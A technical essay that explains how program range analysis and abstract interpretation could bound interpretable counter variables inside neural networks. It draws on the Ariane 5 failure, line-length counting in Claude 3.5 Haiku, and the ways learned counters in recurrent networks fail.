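# Proving bounds on interpretable internal variables of neural networks to predict silent failures

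## Counters, overflow and proofs about programs

Static analysis establishes facts about a program without running it. A tool calculates, for each variable, a range that covers every value the variable could take in any execution. Engineers have long used these ranges to find variables that can grow too large for the space the program gives them. Researchers now apply the same methods to neural networks. Some trained networks contain quantities that behave much like program variables, such as a count of the brackets still open in a text or of the characters so far on a line. A proof about the possible values of one of these quantities could give advance warning if that quantity can leave the range that the rest of the network handles correctly.

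### The Ariane 5 failure

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of roughly 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss to one variable in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The software converted this variable, called horizontal bias, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. On this flight the value was too large.

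The conversion raised an exception, the processor's signal that an operation has gone wrong, and the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any exception. The backup unit ran identical software and had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Miné (2014) gives an estimated cost of more than 370 million dollars in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides on program analysis.

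The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail in this way and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's load under 80 per cent and had reasoned that these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning held for horizontal bias on Ariane 4, the rocket for which the software was first written, because the early part of its trajectory cannot push the variable past the limit. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the unit's specification. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had once needed it to.

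So the claim that this variable stays small was true for one set of flights but not for another. Any claim about a variable's range depends on the inputs in this way, and is of very little use unless the set of inputs is stated. One of Lions's recommendations is to "verify the range of values taken by any internal or communication variables" and to look for unstated assumptions about values in the code.

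A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the error, but nobody ran one. Engineers had already made thousands of corrections during tests and reviews, according to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, but a test covers only the cases that somebody thinks of trying. A range analysis covers all permitted inputs at once and must include every value that can occur. Given Ariane 5's velocities, it would have had to report that horizontal bias might exceed 32,767.

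The accident did much to advance the method. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021), in *History of Abstract Interpretation*, recount that a team from the French research institute INRIA examined the faulty code with a prototype analyser written by one of its members, Alain Deutsch. They add that Deutsch co-founded the company PolySpace in 1999 to develop the analyser for industry. Work on another analyser, Astrée, began in Paris in 2001. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, describe its use on the primary fly-by-wire software of commercial airliners and on docking software for the cargo spacecraft Jules Verne.

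### Abstract interpretation on a five-line loop

These tools rest on abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in Grenoble in the 1970s and presented in full at a conference in 1977. The tools run the program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. The simplest useful description is an interval, which gives the lowest and highest possible values. The loop below adapts one from the Cousots' first report (1975) and adds a last line that stores the counter in a small integer format.

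```
j := 1
while j <= 10 do
    j := j + 1
end
store j as an 8-bit signed integer   (largest value: 127)
```

When this program runs, `j` increases from 1 to 11 and the loop stops, and 11 fits into 8 bits. An interval analysis must establish this without running the program. Before the loop, `j` lies in [1, 1]. One pass through the body can make it 2, so at the top of the loop `j` lies in [1, 2]. Another pass gives [1, 3], and so on. Here the interval stops growing after ten rounds. With a limit of a million it would take a million rounds, and for a loop with no limit the analysis would never finish. The Cousots solved this problem with widening, which sets a bound to infinity when it keeps growing. The interval at the top of the loop becomes [1, +∞), and since the program leaves the loop only when `j` exceeds 10, the interval afterwards is [11, +∞).

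That interval is an over-approximation, meaning a set that contains every value that can occur and possibly some that cannot. It contains the correct value, 11, but also 128, which never occurs. The analyser therefore raises a false alarm at the last line, warning of a possible overflow in a program that has none.

A second step, narrowing, replaces the infinite upper bound with a finite one. The analyser goes through the loop once more, starting from [1, +∞) and applying the loop condition. Inside the loop `j` is at most 10, so it lies in [1, 10], and after the increment it lies in [2, 11]. Including the starting value, 1, gives [1, 11] at the top of the loop. The program can therefore leave the loop only when `j` is 11, so the last line is safe. Because `j` starts in [1, 11] and no iteration takes it outside, the interval is an inductive invariant, which proves the bound.

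A proof method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property one way or the other. Cousot's online introduction, *Abstract Interpretation*, gives debugging as an example of an unsound method, because it leaves out some executions. No automatic tool can be both sound and complete for all programs, because the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Astrée and similar tools are designed to be sound and to always finish their analysis. Bertrane and colleagues note that such tools will fail on infinitely many programs and succeed on infinitely many others.

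If a sound analyser reports that a variable stays in range, the variable does so for every input the analysis covers. If the analyser raises an alarm, the variable may really leave its range, or the description may be too coarse, and finding out which takes more work. Urban illustrates this with a shopping bill in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*. Four items cost €14.20 in total. Rounding each price up to a whole euro gives an estimate of €16, and rounding up to the next half euro gives €15. Both estimates are sound, but for a shopper carrying €15 the first raises a false alarm, while the second shows that the money is enough.

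### The parts of a network

A neural network is also a program, usually one without loops. Each of its layers turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Most of the arithmetic happens in affine layers, which compute *Wx* + *b*, where *x* is the incoming vector and *W* and *b* are the weights and biases set by training. Simple non-linear functions between these layers act on each number separately. The most common in verification work is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from −1 to 1. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls each position in one of these vectors a neuron, and its value on a given input its activation.

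Intervals pass through such a network much as they pass through the loop. Urban works through a toy network with six inputs, each between −1 and 1, that decides whether an aircraft should land or go around. The first neuron's value lies in [−2.90, 6.14] before ReLU and in [0, 6.14] after it. The intervals widen in later layers. All the upper bounds in the third layer of neurons exceed 100, one in the fourth layer exceeds 1,000, and the final margin between the two decisions lies in [−6171.35, 5000]. The property to be proved is that this margin stays positive, so the analysis raises an alarm, which is false. The lower bound of −6171.35 assumes that two neurons in the fourth layer reach their maxima of about 1,054 and 191 together, but no input makes them do so, because activations that push the first one up push the second one down. Intervals don't capture how neurons vary together, and much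 of the later work on verifying networks consists of finding descriptions that do and are still practical to compute.

Complete methods exist for some networks. Singh and colleagues note that checking whether a plain ReLU network gives stable answers under small changes to its input is decidable but NP-complete, so the time required may grow exponentially with the network's size.

Counting needs memory, and two designs supply it in different ways. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) goes through its input one symbol at a time and carries a vector called the cell state from each step to the next. Three gates, each a sigmoid with values between 0 and 1, control it. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate *i* sets how much of a newly computed candidate *g* enters, and the output gate sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives. For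 each entry the update is

*c*(new) = *f* × *c*(old) + *i* × *g*

where *g* comes from a tanh and so lies between −1 and 1. With *f* and *i* close to 1, and *g* close to +1 on an opening bracket and −1 on a closing one, the entry *c* counts open brackets. On all other symbols *i* has to stay close to 0.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, has no such step-by-step memory within a single pass. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own result to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. Information moves between tokens through attention. For each token, an attention head gives a positive weight to that token and each earlier one, with weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of vectors computed from them. Averaging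 makes counting awkward. If 5 of the 50 tokens so far are opening brackets and the head weights all 50 equally, the average gives the proportion 0.1, and the network has to recover the number 5 from it by other means.

Transformers also apply layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Doubling every entry beforehand makes almost no difference to the result. Layer normalization would therefore erase a count stored only as a vector's length, so the network has to encode the count in the vector's direction.

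Researchers usually look for such a quantity with a linear probe. They record the network's activations *h* on many texts whose true count is known, then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is as close as possible to that count. A good fit shows that the count is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

### How a learned counter differs from a program variable

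A programmer who declares a 16-bit integer fixes its limits in advance, and anyone reading the code can look them up. A learned counter has no declared type, and it may be spread over hundreds of neurons that mean nothing individually. Singh and colleagues point out that because neurons lack the kind of meaning program variables have, it is unclear whether a proof about them rests on anything sensible. Interpretability research can supply the missing meaning for at least some quantities, but not their limits. The number format of an activation can hold values far beyond any plausible count. The limit that matters depends on what the later layers do with the value, and it has to be found because nobody specified it.

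A learned counter is also approximate. The variable `j` in the loop is exactly 7 after six increments, whereas a learned counter might hold 6.9 or 7.2, and small errors can build up. Suppose an LSTM adds exactly 1 at each step but has a forget gate of 0.99 where perfect counting requires 1. After 10 steps the cell holds about 9.6, which still rounds to the right answer. After 100 steps it holds about 63.4, and it never exceeds 100 however long the input is. This error would be hard to notice when training on short texts.

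The last difference is that a network raises no exception when its counter goes wrong. On Ariane 5 the software handled the exception badly, but the unit saved a record of it that investigators later recovered from the debris. An affine layer or a ReLU accepts any ordinary number and returns another, so a wrong count passes to the next layer and the network's output looks as fluent as ever. This is a silent failure, meaning that the mechanism gives a wrong value and nothing in the output signals an error.

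Ordinary software has also failed in this way. On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an incoming missile, and 28 soldiers died. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and a tiny rounding error in converting that count to seconds had grown to a third of a second after about 100 hours of operation. No variable overflowed and no exception occurred, so this is probably the closer of the two precedents for a learned counter.

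Suppose researchers have found a state variable in a trained network, meaning a quantity the network computes internally and uses later. Suppose they also have a readout, a function that calculates the variable's value from internal activations. Can they prove that, for every input in a stated set, the variable stays within its safe range, the values for which the rest of the network still uses it correctly? Such a proof is called a range certificate. If the proof fails, or real inputs fall outside that set, can the calculated bounds still be used in a runtime monitor, a check that runs beside the model and raises an alarm while the output looks normal? The answers depend on how faithful the readout is, how tight the bounds are, how large a network the methods can handle, and what kind of error occurs. For example, a counter that holds 63.4 when the true number is 100 may be well inside its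 safe range, so the analysis must also include the true count to catch the error.

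## Finding the variable and confirming that the model uses it

A range certificate is informative only if the readout measures a quantity that the network uses. To establish this, researchers propose a variable that the task seems to require, then fit a readout to activations from inputs where they know the true value. They then change the value inside the network and check whether the output changes as it should. Finally, they test the readout on inputs unlike those they fitted it on, since a monitor is most useful on unfamiliar inputs.

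### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers had found counters in LSTMs years earlier, but the most detailed study of one in a commercial language model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. Many emails, court rulings and source files have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit, although its input consists only of tokens, without their character counts. The researchers removed the newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, breaking lines only between words. At every width, Haiku predicts newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

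They settled on the character count, which is the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token. They had first fitted probes and made little progress, partly because their targets mixed the position in the line with the line's total width, which the model represents separately. They also did not expect to find the width only at newline tokens. They made more progress by decomposing the activations into features, which are directions that a separately trained model extracts and that each become active on a recognisable kind of input. Ten of these features follow the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows.

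A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. R² is the share of the variation in the true count that the probe accounts for, so 1 would be perfect. Even with an R² this high, the typical error would be about 5 characters if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. The team also trained a 150-way probe, which computes one score for each possible count and picks the highest, and its typical error is also 5 characters. That is the length of a short word, so the error can change whether the next word appears to fit. Any proof about the readout is subject to the same error, so if a tool proves that the reading never exceeds 145, the true count may still reach 150.

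To see how the model arranges the counts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each of the 150 counts. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the resulting points vary most. Six directions account for 95 per cent of the variance. In this six-dimensional subspace, the points form a twisting curve, similar to a helix, rather than a straight line. This suggests another way to read the count from an activation, by projecting it into the subspace and finding the nearest point on the curve.

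### Changing the count inside the model

A good fit does not show that the model uses the count, so the team ran an ablation experiment. At a single early layer, they set the part of the activation that lies in the count subspace to zero. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces of the same dimension.

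Ablation indicates that the model needs something in the subspace, but that something might not be a count. The substitution experiment is more specific. It uses a prompt with lines of about 50 characters, in which the last line has reached 42 and the next word is "aluminum". The word does not fit, and Haiku gives a newline a probability of 0.79. The team subtracted the average activation for the real count and added the average for some other count *c*:

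*a*(patched) = *a*(original) − *μ*(42) + *μ*(*c*)

They substituted the count at three adjacent early layers and for the last two tokens, giving the earlier token a count 6 lower to keep the two consistent. Changing the six dimensions of the subspace was enough to make Haiku's line breaking change with the substituted count. This is good evidence that the model uses the count, though it comes from one prompt, whereas the ablation covers a whole dataset.

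Two other studies found the same dependence. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break lines at a fixed width. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing the top three count directions at layer 5 of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B sharply increases the error in where the model breaks lines at every width tested.

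An intervention must be judged by its effect on the model's output, and some published interventions are not. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied bracket depth, indentation and similar quantities in three open models. They replaced the values along the three main directions for each quantity with values from a different token, and probe accuracy fell at least 28 times as far as when they did the same along random directions. As they point out, this locates the information but doesn't show whether the text the model generates depends on it.

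### Why the model uses a curve

Haiku has to compare the character count with the line width, which it encodes on a similar curve. An attention head compares the current token with an earlier one by computing a vector from each, multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The larger this sum, called the inner product, the more weight the head gives to the earlier token. If the model stored both quantities along straight lines, the inner product would be proportional to count times width. A count of 42 would give 2,100 at a width of 50, where the line is nearly full, and 4,200 at a width of 100, where it is less than half full. No threshold on the inner product could therefore signal that the end of the line is near.

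The inner product of two points on a circle, by contrast, depends only on the angle between them and is largest when they coincide. Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call boundary heads, that turn the count curve slightly so that the inner product peaks when the count is just below the width. One such head would not be enough to estimate the characters remaining, because its output is similar with 5 left and with 17 left. Several heads with different offsets together give a clear estimate.

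Later layers represent this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary fitted to average activations gives a higher score to a position that needs a newline than to one that doesn't about 91 per cent of the time.

A curve also makes the counts easier to distinguish. Keeping 150 counts apart on a straight line would require some very long activation vectors, and layer normalization removes differences in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

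Suppose a tool proves that the linear readout *w*·*h* + *b* stays between 0 and 150 for every input in a stated set. The readout measures the activation along one direction, but the curve that the boundary heads use extends through about six. An activation could therefore give a reading of 80 and still lie far from the curve, where no ordinary line of 80 characters would put it. The proof would be correct, but we would not know how the boundary heads would respond to that activation.

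A more useful certificate would also limit the distance from the curve. Another option is the 150-way probe. Its scores are linear functions of the activation, so a tool can treat them as one more affine layer, but it then has to compare 150 numbers instead of using the single output of the simple linear probe. The simple probe is the easiest to bound and probably good enough for a rough alarm, but a certificate meant to guarantee correct line breaking needs a readout that follows the curve.

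### Inserted characters that upset the line break

How Haiku builds the count also explains one of its failures. Several heads in the first layer attend to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. Their output amounts to the number of tokens since the newline times the average token length, about 4 characters, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97. The model measures line width in a similar way, with heads that attend from one newline to the previous one, so both measurements depend on finding the right starting point.

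In a git diff, which lists changes to a set of files, the string "@@" marks the start of a changed passage, so it can make sense to measure a line from there. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in such text, some heads that normally attend to the previous newline attend to "@@" instead. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines, the heads shifted part of their attention to it, and the newline prediction failed.

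To test how specific this effect was, the team inserted 180 pairs of characters, half of them a repeated character, at the same two positions. Most pairs had a moderate effect, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. Whether the two characters were the same made no clear difference. A few pairs, including "@@", "||", ">>", "}}" and ";|", seriously disrupted the prediction, and most of these look like code or delimiters. The effect on the newline prediction correlated with how much attention the inserted pair drew away from the usual target. Haiku also made errors with "@@" when asked directly which of two texts was shorter. Its answers suggest that it measured only the part after "@@".

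This failure is silent because the text still reads well if Haiku continues the line with "aluminum", even though the line is too long. A range check could easily miss the error, since a length measured from "@@" is within the usual limits. A certificate that covers only prose without strings like "@@" would not apply to the altered prompt.

### Open models and longer lines

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from the technology company T-Tech, repeats part of the study on models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, the table gives the share of line ends at which the top prediction contained a newline, and the layer where a linear probe predicted the count best.

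| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range over four sizes) | 6 | 0.363 |

The main finding carries over. In the stronger models, the average activations again form a smooth curve ordered by count, and three directions account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance. The probes fit less well than in Haiku, and the best layer, unlike Haiku's, is never one of the first two. The smaller Pythia model has a slightly better probe score than the larger one but predicts far fewer newlines correctly, so a readable count is not enough for the task. T-Tech describes the probe evidence as correlational, which leaves the Llama ablation as the main causal result in an open model.

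Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor T-Tech wrapped text at more than 150 characters. T-Tech found that the helix makes one full turn in about 155 characters in three of the models. That is so close to the line length in the test that it may reflect the choice of data more than a fixed property of the models. Neither study shows whether the models count accurately on longer lines, or whether a readout fitted on shorter lines would work on longer ones.

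### Readouts beyond the data they were fitted on

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe to read the number of items in a list from a language model's activations, using lists of 3 to 10 items, and then tested it on lists of 11 to 15. At every layer, the probe's average reading levelled off at about 9.9 whatever the true length, and none of its readings were correct. But when a probe was trained on all the lengths except one, and the omitted length was between 11 and 14, it was correct on more than 70 per cent of the lists of that length. The activations did contain the larger counts, but not along the direction that the first probe had learned.

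A monitor built on that first probe would be misleading, because its reading stays near 10 on the lists that should trigger an alarm. An engineer who proved an upper bound on that reading might wrongly conclude that long lists never occur. Establishing the variable therefore includes testing the readout at the edge of its range and beyond, since a bound on the readout can't serve as a warning if the readout levels off while the true value rises.

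Other readouts fail for different reasons. The bracket-depth probes that Bassi and Tomar trained were at least 99 per cent accurate on their training data but only 53 to 57 per cent accurate on new data. They attribute this to the probes learning to recognise particular bracket tokens, which tended to occur at particular depths. For counts, Bai and Mehrotra found in *Count Me If You Can* that the average activations for neighbouring high counts lie 3 to 6 times closer together than those for low counts in two models of about 30 billion parameters. The same error in the activation therefore causes a larger error in the reading for high counts, so a single tolerance for the whole range would be too optimistic for them.

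A readout can also be right while the model's answer is wrong. When the models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true number of items in 85 to 96 per cent of cases. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traced one such failure to a block about 85 to 93 per cent of the way through the network that overwrites the correct count with a fixed wrong answer. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) found that the directions encoding counts are almost perpendicular to those that the output layer uses for digits. In all these models, a certificate for the early count could hold on every input while the model still gave wrong answers. The evidence that the model uses the variable therefore has to come from the same task and layers as the certificate.

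### Testing a whole explanation

The experiments so far deal with one variable at a time. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, ask what would validate a complete explanation, by which they mean a readable program that supposedly goes through the same steps as the network. They borrow two functions from abstract interpretation. The abstraction function *α* turns activations into the program's values, which is the job of a readout. The concretization function *γ* turns a value back into activations, much as Gurnee and colleagues did with their average activation for each count. The explanation has to meet four conditions, or axioms:

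- **Prefix equivalence.** Run the network through its first *i* components and apply the readout. The result matches what the program computes in its first *i* steps.
- **Component equivalence.** Apply the readout to the network's activations just before component *i* and carry out only step *i* of the program. The result matches the readout just after component *i*.
- **Prefix replaceability.** Let the program replace the first *i* components, convert its result with *γ* and run the rest of the network. The final output stays the same.
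- **Component replaceability.** Let the program replace component *i* alone. The final output again stays the same.

Each condition has to hold with a probability of at least 1 − *ε* for inputs from a stated distribution. The first, for example, reads

Pr[ *α*ᵢ(network's first *i* components on *x*) = program's first *i* steps on *α*₀(*x*) ] ≥ 1 − *ε*

The components also need to be checked together, because their errors can add up. If each of 20 components is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as 20 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues estimate *ε* by counting violations on test inputs and report the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. This takes little compute, but the result is statistical and covers typical inputs, unlike a proof that a circuit matches the model on every input.

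They tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies all its clauses. Each clause joins two variables, or their negations, with "or". Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76 per cent of the test formulas correctly. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the clauses and the second tests the possible assignments, using 34 neurons.

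The readout for the first layer recovered the clauses of every test formula if the order of the two variables in a clause was ignored. With order included, *ε* rose from 0.00004 to 0.849. Ignoring order is reasonable here because order doesn't affect the answer, but the gap shows how much the result depends on which internal values count as equal. This choice also mattered in a check of an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition. The explanation matched perfectly when internal values with the same later effects counted as equal, but for one component it failed on every input when the values were only rounded to one decimal place.

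For the second layer of the 2-SAT network, they compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, each neuron responds if any of a certain set of assignments satisfies the formula. The more detailed one uses decision trees. The simple description predicts the neurons less well (an *ε* of 0.309 against 0.182), but it changes the final answer less often when it replaces that part of the network (0.003 against 0.013). Judging by outputs alone would therefore favor the simple description, which would be the wrong choice for a monitor that reads internal values because it matches those values less closely.

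Palumbo and colleagues also consider how much a readout should be allowed to compute. Suppose a network holds 1/*x* at a point where the explanation has *x*. A readout that can compute anything can take the reciprocal, so the wrong explanation will pass every test. A linear readout cannot do this, since no straight line meets the curve of 1/*x* in more than two points. This is a good argument for simple readouts, but a strictly linear one would misdescribe the count in Haiku. For a counter, a sensible compromise is to fix the subspace and the curve in advance, let the readout only find the nearest point on the curve, and repeat the substitution experiment on many prompts, including some with unfamiliar strings and long lines.

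## How learned counters fail

Learned counters can fail in at least five ways. A range check, which raises an alarm when the reading leaves the safe range, detects only some of them.

| Failure | What happens | Does a range check detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The counter nears a ceiling, and all higher counts look alike | Yes, if it reads the value before the ceiling applies |
| Drift | Small errors in each step add up | Rarely, because the wrong value is usually a plausible one |
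| Precision stall | Adding 1 no longer changes the stored number | Yes, if the upper limit lies below the stall |
| Misleading input | The input triggers the wrong step or a false start | Rarely |
| Output failure | The count is right but the answer is wrong | No |

### Counters that reach a ceiling

Some recurrent networks cannot hold a large count, however they are trained. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, worked out which designs can, assuming limited numerical precision and one step of computation per symbol. The simplest recurrent network computes its new state as the tanh of a weighted sum of the old state and the input. This keeps the state between −1 and 1, so counting further requires smaller steps. Training can find steps small enough for the counts in the training data, but higher counts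 push the state towards the end of its range, where another step changes almost nothing. The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM, has the same limit because its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a value between −1 and 1. An LSTM's cell state and the state of a recurrent network with ReLU have no such limit, so both networks can keep adding.

Weiss and colleagues trained a small LSTM and a small GRU on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, which contain n copies of the letter a followed by n copies of b, with n up to 100. The LSTM counted in individual entries of its cell state and worked well up to n = 256. The GRU had no clear counter, and it accepted strings with one b too many starting at n = 39, which was within its training range.

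Even an LSTM usually passes only a bounded version of its count to the rest of the network, because its output is normally the tanh of the cell state multiplied by the output gate. Suppose the cell state rises by 1 for each open bracket. Its tanh is 0.76 for one bracket and 0.96 for two, and in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly 1 for both 10 and 100. Later layers can still detect whether any bracket is open, which is enough for bracket matching, but they cannot distinguish 10 open brackets from 100.

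In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They found that the classifier loses the count once the outputs for successive counts differ by less than its numerical precision. Its score can stay high despite this if the incorrect test strings look very different from the correct ones, because it can then reject them without an accurate count.

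A range check on the cell state can detect saturation, because engineers can set its upper limit at the value above which later layers no longer distinguish counts. The same check after the tanh would miss it, because tanh outputs always stay between −1 and 1.

### Drift

An LSTM counts exactly only if its gates reach their limits of 0 and 1, and training rarely pushes them that far. Weiss and colleagues describe a counter that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b. After 100 of each, it holds 1 instead of 0, as if one a were still unmatched. Their LSTM began to make this kind of error beyond n = 256, rejecting correct strings and accepting strings with one extra b.

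El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, measured how far into a sequence such counters stay correct. They trained networks with a single memory cell on balanced bracket strings of 2 to 50 tokens. After each token, the network had to predict which brackets could come next, which required tracking whether any bracket was still open. The results cover ten models of each type. The ten ReLU models were the best of thirty, because many ReLU networks did not learn the task at all.

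On strings of 52 to 100 tokens, the LSTMs got 100 per cent right on average, the GRUs 92.5 per cent and the ReLU networks 74.2 per cent. A developer who tested the LSTMs at these lengths, up to twice their training length, would have found almost nothing wrong. But the LSTMs and GRUs failed on every one of 100 strings of 1,000 tokens. On average, the LSTMs made their first error at token 917 and the GRUs at token 473. The ReLU networks' first error came at token 872 on average, but they varied much more, and one of them got 4 per cent of the long strings right, more than any other model.

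Longer training did not solve the problem. LSTMs with a lower validation loss tended to fail later (R² = 0.51), but no LSTM in the study processed a 1,000-token string without failing.

El-Naggar and colleagues tested the counters on a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. The true depth rises to 500 and returns to 0 only at token 1,000, so the position of the first error indicates how the counter's steps up compare with its steps down. They ran 60 models of each type, saved at different stages of training. Most LSTMs failed shortly before token 1,000, because their counters fell faster than they had risen and reached zero while some brackets were still open. Most ReLU networks failed at token 1,000, because their counters were still above zero. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, because their steps down are especially large when the count is high.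 An LSTM trained by Weiss and colleagues had erred in the opposite direction from these LSTMs, so the design alone does not determine the direction of the error, and engineers have to measure it for each trained network.

A range check can catch this error too late or miss it entirely. Suppose a counter rises by 0.99 for each opening bracket and falls by 1 for each closing bracket. On a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, it peaks at 495, reaches 0 at token 995 with five brackets still open, and ends at −5. A check with a lower limit of 0 raises an alarm only after the network has already treated the string as complete. If the counter instead rises by 1 and falls by 0.99, it ends at 5 and never leaves the range from 0 to 500, so the check raises no alarm. Detecting the error in advance requires including the true count in the analysis as a reference.

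Newer recurrent designs also drift, some of them sooner. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) trained models on counts up to 50 and tested them on 51 to 100. One-layer LSTMs made no errors, while the newer recurrent designs S4, Mamba and RWKV did much worse. Transformers' results varied with how they encoded token positions. When the task was to count on from a given number, the best transformer reached 99 per cent accuracy, but it failed when the test strings were four times as long as the training strings. The LSTM result fits the earlier experiment, where LSTMs also did well at twice the training length but failed on longer strings.

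S4 and Mamba are state-space models. For a given input symbol, such a model multiplies its old state by a matrix and adds a vector, neither of which depends on the state. This makes the model efficient to train, but Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that it also prevents the model from correcting its errors. The argument is short. Take a model that counts modulo 6, so that 0 follows 5. Six steps of 1 bring every count back to where it started, and together they turn a state *h* into *Ah* + *b*. If the model is exact, they return the states *c*₂ and *c*₃, which stand for the counts 2 and 3, to themselves:

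*Ac*₂ + *b* = *c*₂  and  *Ac*₃ + *b* = *c*₃

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *A*(*c*₃ − *c*₂) = *c*₃ − *c*₂. The matrix therefore leaves any displacement along the line between the two states unchanged. If an error moves the state a tenth of the way from 2 to 3, the error is still there six steps later, and new errors add to it. A network with tanh can pull the state back, because the effect of each step depends on the state.

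Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 symbols and recorded the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy stayed at 90 per cent or more. When counting modulo 6, the tanh network reached 1,000, Mamba reached 60, its successor Mamba-3 reached 100, and the best of the eleven models without state-dependent steps reached 400. The tanh network's result is consistent with the ceiling described earlier, because counting modulo 6 requires only six states. The theorem does not cover LSTMs, whose gates can depend on the state. But an LSTM that counts exactly keeps its forget gate at 1, so any error already in the cell also stays there.

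The same analysis gives a rough time to failure. If the closest states are *M* apart and the error grows by *d* per step, the states become hard to tell apart after about *M*/(2*d*) steps. With *M* = 1 and *d* = 0.001, that is 500 steps. On the related task of tracking permutations, Chung and colleagues measured the spread of states with the same true value, relative to the distance between states with different values. At the greatest length each model could handle, the median ratio was 0.97, so the spread was about as large as the distance. This ratio could be a useful warning in tests, but calculating it requires the true value at every step.

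### When adding 1 changes nothing

Networks store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits. The format bfloat16, common in language models, keeps 8. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁸ = 256, but from there to 512 only every second one. Half precision, another 16-bit format, keeps 11 digits and reaches 2¹¹ = 2,048 before the same thing happens. A counter that adds 1 at each step then stalls:

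- **bfloat16:** 256 + 1 = 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds to 256.
- **Half precision:** 2,048 + 1 = 2,049, which lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050 and rounds to 2,048.

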